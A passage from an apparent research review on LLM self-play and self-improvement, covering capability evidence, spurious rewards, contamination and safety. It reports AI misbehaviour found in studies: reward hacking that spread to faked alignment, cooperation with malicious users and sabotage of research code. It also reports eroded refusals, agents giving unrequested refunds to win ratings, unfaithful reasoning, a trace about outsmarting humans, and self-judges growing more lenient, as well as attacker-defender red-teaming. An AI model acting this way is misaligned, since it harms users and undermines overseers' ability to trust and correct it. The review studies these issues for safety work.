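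Given many attempts, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. A version trained by another team solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one sound derivation for most of these problems. However, one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct isn't sound. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it reaches the correct answer, 73. Programming results are more convincing because a program is unlikely to pass a full set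 of tests by luck.

By contrast, a Qwen model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Those solutions contained ways of reasoning that the smaller model rarely or never produced. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find these itself. Yue and colleagues think that pretraining both helps and hinders this, because it makes sensible attempts likely but also keeps the model close to familiar ones. Programs that learned Go from scratch were not constrained by pretraining and had far fewer possible moves to explore.

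*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) ran a similar test on *Absolute Zero*. The self-play model did better than the base model with few attempts and worse with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that the variety of self-made tasks may have preserved the model's range. It also argues formally that self-play can't produce solutions to which the base model gives no probability. This limit excludes little by itself, since almost every solution has some probability, but in practice training rarely comes across the unlikely ones.

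### Evidence that it can extend a model's reach

Much of the opposing case concerns longer or different training. ProRL, a 2025 recipe, uses more training steps, a wide range of tasks, and periodic resets of the reference model, the earlier version that training keeps the model close to. *What Broke & Why* notes that work on ProRL makes stronger claims of expansion, which the handbook's own experiment did not test. That experiment used a more ordinary recipe. The base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19. The developers cancelled a longer run as a result. A difference of one problem is not evidence of narrowing, but the result shows no sign of expansion either.

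The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied reinforcement learning directly to a model partway through pretraining, and its success rate rose with both one attempt and 32 attempts per question. Training the model first on worked solutions to the same questions greatly raised its success rate with 32 attempts, and reinforcement learning then slightly lowered it. So once a model has learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning may just sharpen the abilities it already has.

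*KARL* (2026) reports that training expanded the abilities of agents that search for information. After three rounds, a GLM 4.5 Air model did better in two attempts than the original did in sixteen. It also solved some training tasks that the original had failed sixteen times. This is a large improvement, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original couldn't do those tasks. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing sixteen times in a row. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models often needed many more attempts than that to match the trained models.

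The two sides may be able to agree about tasks with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making a model more reliable at single steps can make long chains of reasoning solvable. If a task has 40 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 7,500 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 98%, it completes the task 45% of the time. The base model would almost certainly have failed even with 256 attempts. I would call that a new ability, even though training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

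A self-play loop could build on this in stages. Once the model has mastered an easier task, one that was hopeless for the base model may become merely difficult, and training can start to reward solutions to it. Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving loop was designed to work this way, and it proved some theorems that reinforcement learning alone never proved.

Evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that rose from near zero during reinforcement learning, and describes them as new reasoning behaviour. One responds to the standard phrase that introduces a final answer, another to "we can write", and others to the headings of a structured solution. A base model can surely write all of these, so the features may reflect a change in how the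 model tends to write more than a new ability.

Sharpening also depends on what training rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies training for success within k attempts instead of one, which gives less weight to problems the model already solves reliably and more to those it rarely solves. Challenger rewards that favour tasks the model solves about half the time also shift practice away from easy problems, but they give little weight to problems it rarely solves.

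### When random rewards work

Many of these experiments use Qwen models, whose scores can rise for surprising reasons. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using several rewards, some of them useless or wrong, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
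| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random chance | 21.4 |
| Using the required format | 13.8 |

On this model, a majority-vote reward was only 5.7 points better than a random one. Without a random-reward comparison, researchers could therefore mistake gains that almost any training would produce for an effect of their self-play tasks and rewards. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

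Even random rewards can strengthen what a model already tends to do. The proposed explanation is a detail of GRPO called clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 2% once it reaches 2.4%. A token that starts at 90% would have to reach 108%, so the upper limit never applies. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, and responses that do this tend to have better answers. The share of such responses rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

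Another explanation is that the model memorized the test problems during training. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, it reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that test problems had leaked into the training data. It also tested an inverted reward, given for every wrong answer and no right ones. On a benchmark without such leakage, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

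In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model. As training with incorrect rewards continued, Qwen2.5-Math became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama became worse at both. The researchers could raise or lower the effect of contamination on Qwen's scores by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in its middle layers.

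This is good evidence that memory contributes to the gains, but memory doesn't explain all of them. In their tests, Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions it had learned to solve. Scores still rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which they regard as free of leaks. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so they suggest that it had learned a better answer format or begun to use abilities it already had.

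A third group of researchers disputes both accounts. According to *Checking the Checkers*, they argue that the clipping effect is too small and that random rewards also help some strong models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) maintains that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's, though it notes that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt also matters. Its experiments replaced the questions with random tokens and gave random rewards, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

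Some reported gains may come from testing the original model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least improve scores more than putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

Contamination may also affect self-play results, because R-Zero, SPICE and Agent0 all used Qwen3 models, and Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It can't explain every result, since SPICE also improved two models descended from Llama. But a gain by one Qwen model on an old mathematics benchmark is weak evidence of better reasoning.

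### What would count as a new ability?

A convincing test would start with problems that the base model fails over a large, stated number of attempts. If it fails all 1,000 attempts at a problem, its true success rate is probably below 0.3%. A trained model that solves that problem in half of its attempts has improved in a way that matters in practice, whether or not the ability counts as new. The problems should be written after the model's training data was collected, so that it cannot have memorized the solutions, and a program should check the whole solution where possible, to rule out lucky guesses.

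Researchers should also test the base model under fair conditions, including a good prompt with worked examples. They should train two more copies of it for as many steps as the self-play model, one with random rewards and the other on an existing set of problems. If only the self-play model solves the new problems, and this happens in more than one model family, the improvement comes from the loop itself.

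SPICE and other systems that use documents can draw on information that the base model may lack, so the argument that self-training creates no information doesn't apply to them. SPICE's higher average scores could come from new knowledge, better reasoning or sharpening. Testing it on subjects absent from its documents would help to tell these apart.

### Do results on small models apply to frontier models?

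Most self-play experiments use models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Song and colleagues' results suggest that such experiments may underestimate what larger models could gain from judging their own work. Researchers who tested only 7-billion-parameter models on Sudoku would have concluded that self-improvement fails, but the 72-billion-parameter model could almost triple its accuracy by filtering its answers.

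Other results suggest that the gains are larger in small models than they would be in frontier models. Tool-R0, for example, helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model far more than it helped two models twice that size. A weak model can improve a lot just by learning the required format or how to call a tool, whereas a frontier model has already learned both.

The patterns probably transfer better than the numbers. Self-judgement stopped producing gains after two or three rounds at every model size Song and colleagues tested, and Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. But these studies mostly used single-answer tasks and fairly short training. Frontier developers can train for longer and on many more kinds of task, including long ones where better single steps could add up to new abilities. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) examines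 the question on such tasks by comparing publicly available base models with their trained versions. For most frontier models, only the developers can make this comparison, because outsiders can't access the base model.

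## What safety risks come with a model that sets its own training tasks?

Models trained on Absolute Zero's puzzles became less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even though the puzzles are about numbers, lists and strings and the rewards don't depend on how a model responds to such requests. A self-play loop can therefore make a model less safe while its scores rise. This is a separate problem from collapse, in which the model loses ability.

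### Refusals can erode without any harmful task

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after Absolute Zero training, using collections of harmful requests. HarmBench contains 400, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench over 21,000. The two coding models also faced RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious software. Other language models judged the responses. The first three columns give the share of safe responses, and the last gives the share of refusals:

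| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. SALAD-Bench is so large that chance can't explain the drops of 5.7 to 9.4 points on it. The team also repeated the training of the two 7B models for 200 steps, testing them every ten, and found that safety declined gradually.

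The RedCode-Gen result looks worst but is hard to interpret. The 7B coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and only one afterwards. However, a response counts as a refusal only if the model clearly declines, so irrelevant or broken code counts against it. A model that has practised nothing but programming may write code whatever the request. The test doesn't show that the model can write working malware.

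A bigger weakness is that none of the starting models was a finished assistant with full safety training, which is why their initial scores were so low. A base model can also pass a safety test by rambling. If self-play taught it to answer coherently, its safety score would fall even though it had never been cautious.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) largely remove this doubt in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*. They started with three small assistants that already followed instructions and refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests. They trained each for 500 steps with either Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, which they describe as learning mathematics from self-generated problems. Refusals fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at around 70% to 75%.

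In agents, lost caution is harder to separate from greater skill. Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on increasingly difficult tasks from a curriculum generator. The share of unsafe tasks it completed rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. But SEAgent had also become much better at ordinary computer tasks, so it would have completed more unsafe ones even if it were no more willing to try them. A second measure, which counts unsafe intentions whether or not the agent succeeds, also rose in most categories. In one example, the original agent refused to put a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten viewers, while the trained agent started editing the video.

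### Are the self-set tasks to blame?

Shao and colleagues examined the tasks and solutions from a self-play run and found ordinary programming with no harmful content. They then trained the original 7B coding model to imitate the correct solutions. This lowered its HarmBench safety score from 70.5% to 52.25%, more than twice the drop from self-play, which lowered it to 63.5%.

They suggest that safety training is often shallow, and that training a model hard on any other goal can overwrite it. Earlier research they cite found the same effect when people fine-tuned models on harmless data, so self-set tasks are probably not a special cause of the erosion. A direct test would run the same reinforcement learning on programming problems written by people and compare how much safety was lost. The imitation experiment instead changed the training method and kept the tasks the same.

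In ordinary training, the developer chooses the data and can mix in examples of refusing. Self-play makes the problem harder to manage because the challenger writes the data, and training doesn't push it to write safety examples unless someone rewards it for doing so.

Reading the tasks wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each one is harmless. Someone could approve every puzzle in an Absolute Zero run and still miss the erosion, which regular tests of the model's refusals would show. This limits Weston and Foerster's claim that people make progress safer by taking part in every step.

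### Repairing the damage or preventing it

Shao and colleagues tried to restore the ordinary 7B model's safety by training it to prefer the safe response in each of 1,000 pairs. The model handled 256 of HarmBench's 400 requests safely before self-play, 238 after it, and 251 after this additional training. The remaining gap of five requests is too small to distinguish from chance, although they call the result insufficient. A better reason for caution is that the training may work less well on the other models, since they chose the one whose HarmBench score had fallen least.

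Liu and colleagues try to prevent the damage during training. They split the model's internal activity into a large number of features and look for those that make it more likely to refuse a harmful request. These make up less than 2% of the total. The training objective then becomes

L = L_evol − λ · L_anchor

L_evol is the objective that self-play normally maximizes. L_anchor measures how far the activity of the safety features has moved from its original pattern, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The other features can change without penalty.

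They also prove that if L_anchor stays at or below ε, the average probability of refusing harmful requests changes by at most C√ε. Reducing the permitted movement to a quarter therefore halves the limit on the change. However, C depends on the model and could be large, so the limit may be loose. The guarantee also holds only if the selected features control refusals, which the team checked by intervening on them. Liu and colleagues report that the method preserved refusals better than adding a separate reward for safe responses, and that it reduced ability only slightly. But an agent could keep refusing obviously harmful requests while becoming more willing to exceed its permissions.

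An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. When these strategies were added to its prompt, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the rate to 66.9%.

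*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also test agents before and after they accumulate experience. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines how an agent that succeeds by unsafe means can save its method as a skill and reuse it. These agents don't necessarily set their own tasks, but a self-play agent with a memory could develop unsafe behavior through both its weights and its memory. The memory is easier to fix, because a developer can read and delete a stored strategy but can't do the same with a change spread over billions of weights.

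### The alarming trace in the Absolute Zero paper

While writing a puzzle at training step 132, a Llama-3.1-8B model planned an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" meant to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and write that their method may still need oversight. People often cite the output as a sign that self-play makes models hostile.

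The instructions explain most of the model's plan. The challenger's prompt calls for a puzzle that demands deep reasoning, describes it as an "I.Q. test" for a "test subject" and lists difficulty among the criteria. The reward is also highest for puzzles that the solver rarely gets right. The plan is an exaggerated version of this assignment, and it could only have led to a Python puzzle, which the interpreter would then check.

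Zhao and colleagues say that the Llama model occasionally produced such text, but they print only one example and don't count the others. Without a count, nobody can tell whether such passages became more common during training or whether the untrained model wrote them too. To show that the model's aims had changed, researchers would need to find changes in its behavior on prompts that don't ask it to outwit anyone. The refusal tests come much closer to doing this.

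### Can cheating on tasks spread to other behaviour?

A self-play loop gives a model many chances to earn rewards it doesn't deserve. In Self-Challenging Agents, many draft tasks had checking functions that accepted the wrong action. The model might learn mistakes specific to those tasks, or a more general lesson, such as to get around its instructions whenever that earns a reward.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence for this wider effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tasks. It pretended to share its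 developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code.

Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Three other measures did help:

- The researchers could prevent the cheating itself.
- They could use a wider variety of situations in safety training.
- They could tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, which they call inoculation prompting.

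With inoculation prompting, the model still cheats, but the wider misconduct largely disappears. This is probably because a model with permission to cheat isn't learning to act against its instructions when it cheats.

This experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour, but it doesn't show how often that would happen, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose environments where it could. The result is about flawed training environments in general, since the tasks didn't come from a challenger. It applies to self-play because a challenger that writes its own checks can produce many flawed environments.

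Inoculation prompting would only partly solve the problem in a self-play loop. Even if cheating no longer made the solver misbehave elsewhere, it would still inflate the pass rate and make tasks look easier than they are. The challenger uses that rate to choose what to write next. Preventing cheating, for example with the near misses that Zhou and colleagues required in every task, protects both the solver and the challenger.

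Shao and colleagues describe a similar effect in agents that remember how users rated them. They wrote 40 test cases in which the agent's records linked some unhelpful action to high ratings. In one case, an agent whose refunds had earned good ratings gave a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy. In one run, GPT-5 acted against the interests of the user or the company in 14 of the 40 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39. Without the records, no model did so in any case. The results show that a capable model may follow a poor measure of success even when nobody has trained it to. The figures don't predict how often agents would go wrong in normal use, because the researchers wrote the records to be misleading.

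### A loop that changes its own standard

Chen and colleagues rank the signals a loop can use to decide what counts as an improvement, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided self-assessment. They reserve the word "verifier" for checks whose verdicts are guaranteed to be sound and call anything learned or prompted a "judge".

The loops in this report fall between those two ends. The order in the middle of this table is approximate, and the last column concerns what an outsider could do to check a verdict later:

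| What decides | Example | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker | The Lean compiler in Self-Guided Self-Play | Run the proof again |
| A program or tests | Absolute Zero | Run the code again and look for gaps in the tests |
| An answer from a document | SPICE | Compare the question and answer with the text |
| A fixed model as judge | SCOPE | Ask the same judge again, or compare it with people |
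| A vote among the model's answers | R-Zero | Solve the question independently |
| A judge that changes during training | Self-Rewarding Language Models | Recover the version that gave the verdict, then find an outside standard |

The last kind is the hardest to audit because a higher score can come from better answers or a more generous judge. Suppose a model's average score for its own answers rises from 6 to 8 out of 10. An auditor can have the new judge score the old answers. If it gives them 8 as well, the answers probably haven't improved. If it gives them 5, the new answers are better by the new judge's standard, but the old judge might disagree. The auditor then needs evidence from outside the loop to decide which judge is right.

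The problem gets worse if the system also chooses which changes to keep without human review. A more lenient judge approves more changes, including changes to itself, and each version then approves the next. Weston and Foerster worry more broadly that a fully autonomous system might work towards "solving AI" without considering human needs.

Such loops are rare, partly because self-assessment works badly. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while accuracy improved less and less consistently. The revisions moved the text towards what the revising model would have written itself. Chen and colleagues report that nearly all the new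 systems they surveyed use an outside signal when a model criticizes its own work, and they call this "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". So even developers who only want better results have a reason to keep outside checks, at least for now.

A strong verifier does not make a loop safe in other ways. Absolute Zero is near the top of the table, but its models still lost some of their safety. The interpreter can reliably check whether a puzzle answer is correct, but it can't check behaviour that the puzzles don't test.

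### Reasoning that people can't follow

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see how it reached an answer and whether it cheated. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing in it keeps that reasoning clear or even correct. Weston and Foerster list drift away from human reasoning as an open problem for models that learn from their own output.

The Absolute Zero paper contains two mild examples. In one, a model reasons in English about a list of numbers but inserts a remark in Chinese about avoiding repeated pairs. A reader can translate the remark, so it is more odd than dangerous.

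The second case is more serious. A program checks whether a word starts with "code", and the Llama model has to predict its output for "cookie". The first four letters are "cook", so the output is "False". In its reasoning, the model claims that a variable contains "codecandide", a word that appears nowhere in the program, and that the test is satisfied "for a minute". It then gives the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues present this as a sign that the model has become better at keeping track of a program's state. But anyone who relied on the written reasoning would be misled, and the training would still give the answer full reward.

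Neither example shows that self-set tasks make reasoning less readable, since the same reward on problems written by people would leave the reasoning just as unconstrained. Weston and Foerster also list the drift in reasoning as an issue with reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, while their concerns about self-challenging are the quality, correctness and variety of the tasks. Self-play could indirectly make reasoning less readable if it allowed much longer training without human examples, but testing this would require a comparison with equally long training on human-written tasks.

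### Self-play as safety training

Self-play can also make models safer if the game rewards safety. In *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025), one model alternates between an attacker, which writes prompts meant to produce a harmful response, and a defender, which responds to them. A separate reward model determines which role wins. A defender trained against a fixed set of attacks learns to handle those but may fail against new ones. In this setup, the attacks change as the defender improves, and the resulting model was more robust than one trained against an attacker that didn't learn.

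The paper also proves that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither role can do better by changing its strategy, the defender will respond safely to any attack. Real training may never reach that point. A response also counts as safe in the proof if the reward model accepts it, even if the reward model is wrong.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a similar game. An outside language model receives the rules on prohibited uses and scores each response from 1 (safest) to 5, based on how far the response serves the attacker's purpose and how serious the violation is. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so the two roles can't both raise their rewards by cooperating on attacks that only look dangerous.

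A defender that faces only attacks can win by refusing everything, so training also has to reward usefulness, for example by including harmless requests. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which uses three roles, notes that balancing safety and usefulness remains a challenge. In tests for *SafeEvolve* (2026), a method that improves agents' safety using their own experience, ordinary GRPO training improved some safety measures but made agents much less useful with tools. One existing safety method reduced harmful behaviour to a very low level in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the model's performance on harmless tasks collapsed. *SafeEvolve* reports a better balance, with the lowest success rate for attacks hidden in an agent's data on both models tested.

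These results are consistent with the evidence of erosion, since in both cases the model gets better at what earns a reward and may get worse at what doesn't. But they show that self-play doesn't always cause erosion. A next experiment could mix attacks and harmless requests into a loop like Absolute Zero and test whether the model keeps both its gains and its refusals. But a model that uses the same weights to attack and defend also learns to write better attacks, so developers would have to make sure that users couldn't easily call on that skill.

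### What developers can check before and during training

In industries such as nuclear power, operators often have to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could write one before a large training run. If the dataset is fixed, the developer could inspect it as part of the evidence. With self-play, most of the tasks don't exist before the run starts, and Shao and colleagues' results suggest that inspecting them would be little help anyway.

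The argument would have to rely on how the developer will control the loop and measure its effects. Shao and colleagues recommend running a set of safety tests on each change before it takes effect, keeping a permanent record of changes, and saving versions known to be safe so developers can return to them. They also want a person to review any attempt to change the system's basic goals or safety limits. For training, the most useful addition would be a rule, fixed in advance, for when to stop. A developer might pause if the refusal rate falls by more than three percentage points, or if the model starts refusing many more harmless requests.

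Such checks would have caught the safety losses in all the Absolute Zero experiments, where refusals fell steadily and standard tests detected the decline. Sudden changes are harder to catch. In a simulated customer service test by Shao and colleagues, an agent with a memory behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then gave an unreasonable customer a refund and received a high rating. Its safety had collapsed by round 60, but a developer who tested it only at round 50 would have approved it.

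## Do people and AI systems improve each other in practice?

The case for co-improvement assumes that people and AI systems make each other better, which can mean three things. A person and an AI system may do better work together than either would alone. The person may become more capable, and remain so without the AI. The AI may become more capable because a person took part in the research. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a programmer who pastes in an assistant's code may finish sooner without learning anything or improving the assistant.

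The evidence for better joint work comes mostly from individual cases. What people learn depends heavily on how they use the AI, and almost nobody has measured what the AI gains.

### Is the pair better than its better member?

A fair test compares a person and an AI system working together with whichever of them does better alone. Suppose a doctor reads 80% of scans correctly, an AI system reads 90% correctly, and together they read 85% correctly. The AI has helped the doctor, but the hospital would get more correct readings from the AI alone.

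Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, applied this test to 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They tended to lose on tasks that required a decision and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Pairs also tended to gain when the person was the better partner and lose when the AI was. That last pattern is a problem for Weston and Foerster, who expect AI to overtake people at everything, because it suggests that pairs would then tend to do worse than the AI alone. But these experiments are dated, because none of them involved agents that can run research projects for days.

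*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system built for joint research. A mathematician agrees on a question and goals with a coordinating agent, which divides the work among other agents. These search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs in parallel. Reviewer agents must approve each report. The mathematician can read the drafts and redirect the work at any time.

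One early user, Marc Lackenby, gave the system an open question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems in group theory. Mathematicians can specify a group by listing generators and the relations they satisfy. The list is "just finite" if the group is finite but dropping any relation makes it infinite. For example, one generator a with the relation a² = 1 gives a group of two elements. Without that relation, the powers of a never repeat and the group is infinite, so the list is just finite. Adding the redundant relation a⁴ = 1 gives a list that is no longer just finite, because dropping the new relation leaves the same two-element group. The question was whether every finite group has a just finite list.

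Some agents tried to prove this and others tried to disprove it. They first produced a proof that a reviewer agent rejected because it had a gap. Lackenby read it anyway, thought the strategy was very clever, and saw from the reviewer's criticism how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. Lackenby generalized the result and added examples, and the agents found two minor issues for him to fix in a final review.

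Here the agents found the strategy and the person repaired it, although people often expect the person to have the idea and the machine to work out the details. Neither had a correct proof before the exchange, but nobody tested whether the agents would have repaired the strategy themselves with more attempts.

Two other cases show different benefits:

- **Gergely Bérczi** gave the system a note on several conjectures, with background and a hint from his earlier work with AlphaEvolve. The agents found that one conjecture failed in the two smallest cases and corrected it. They produced proofs of two of the conjectures, which people were still checking in detail when the paper appeared.
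- **Semon Rezchikov** got a proof of a technical lemma that survived careful checking. In another attempt, the system helped him find out quickly that an approach was a dead end, on which he said he could easily have spent a week.

Zheng and colleagues chose these cases because they went well. They say other users found the system less effective, but they don't count the failures. They also report that agents sometimes revise a flawed argument until the reviewer agents can no longer find the flaw, which can make the flaw harder for people to spot too. Lackenby thought the system worked best for users who already know the field.

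The system also scored 48%, a record at the time, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. Epoch AI ran the test and gave no help between entering the problems and collecting the answers, so the score measures what the agents can do by themselves.

### What happens when people only ask the question?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it has seen before.

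The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, web access, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice on the research. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale. They gave the personas paper a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

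The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired computing environments and produced complete papers. Their research judgement was much worse. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

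AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, and they treated the serious faults in the reviews as similar in importance to the many minor ones.

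A person could have helped with this. The graders also noticed a few interesting minor findings. For example, the personas agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave broadly. A researcher working alongside the agent might have pursued this result, as Lackenby did with the rejected proof. The experiment had no such researcher, so it identified a weakness that people might make up for but didn't test whether they would.

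Two papers are a small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Narayanan, who forecasts that people using AI will stay ahead of AI acting alone, was also a co-author. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same failings, so they are less likely to be due to a quirk of the first setup.

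Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve collaborators for predictions in advance. The median estimate was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. This didn't happen, so even people who study AI research can misjudge which parts of it still need people.

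### What happens when people have already chosen the score?

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better in an Anthropic experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on it looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The behaviours included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

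Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour per attempt, and saw one another's scores. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a benchmark score from 60% to 80% would therefore get 0.5. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 50%, 40% and 20% of the gaps on three benchmarks, its overall score would be the cube root of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 0.34. If it made no progress on one of them, its overall score would be zero. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

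For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, had each written a paper on at least one of the problems, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from every attempt. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, and feedback might well have fixed this.

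The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it is. Suppose 150 methods all have a true score of 30, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of them would score about 38 through luck alone. The agents' best methods also worked on larger models and on benchmarks the agents had never seen, so luck can't explain the whole improvement, but it could still exaggerate their lead over the human ideas.

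In a second experiment, which is more informative about joint work, the team started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Agents given a human idea had to try it faithfully before they could change or abandon it. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that specific human advice led an agent to build a much harder benchmark. The results may differ because people did different jobs in the two experiments. Li and colleagues' human helper influenced what the benchmark should measure and how to build it. In the Anthropic experiment, people had already chosen the problems, benchmarks, scoring formula and rules, so the agents only had to raise a score they could measure every half hour or so. All the agents had also read published human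 research, so the runs without a researcher's idea were not free of human ideas.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues distinguish deciding what is worth evaluating from judging whether a line of work has succeeded. Choosing a research direction requires both, in that order. The Anthropic team had settled both questions before the agents began. Kirgis and colleagues' agents started with a research question but had to decide what evidence would answer it and whether they had found enough. People seem to contribute most before anyone has decided how to score answers to the question.

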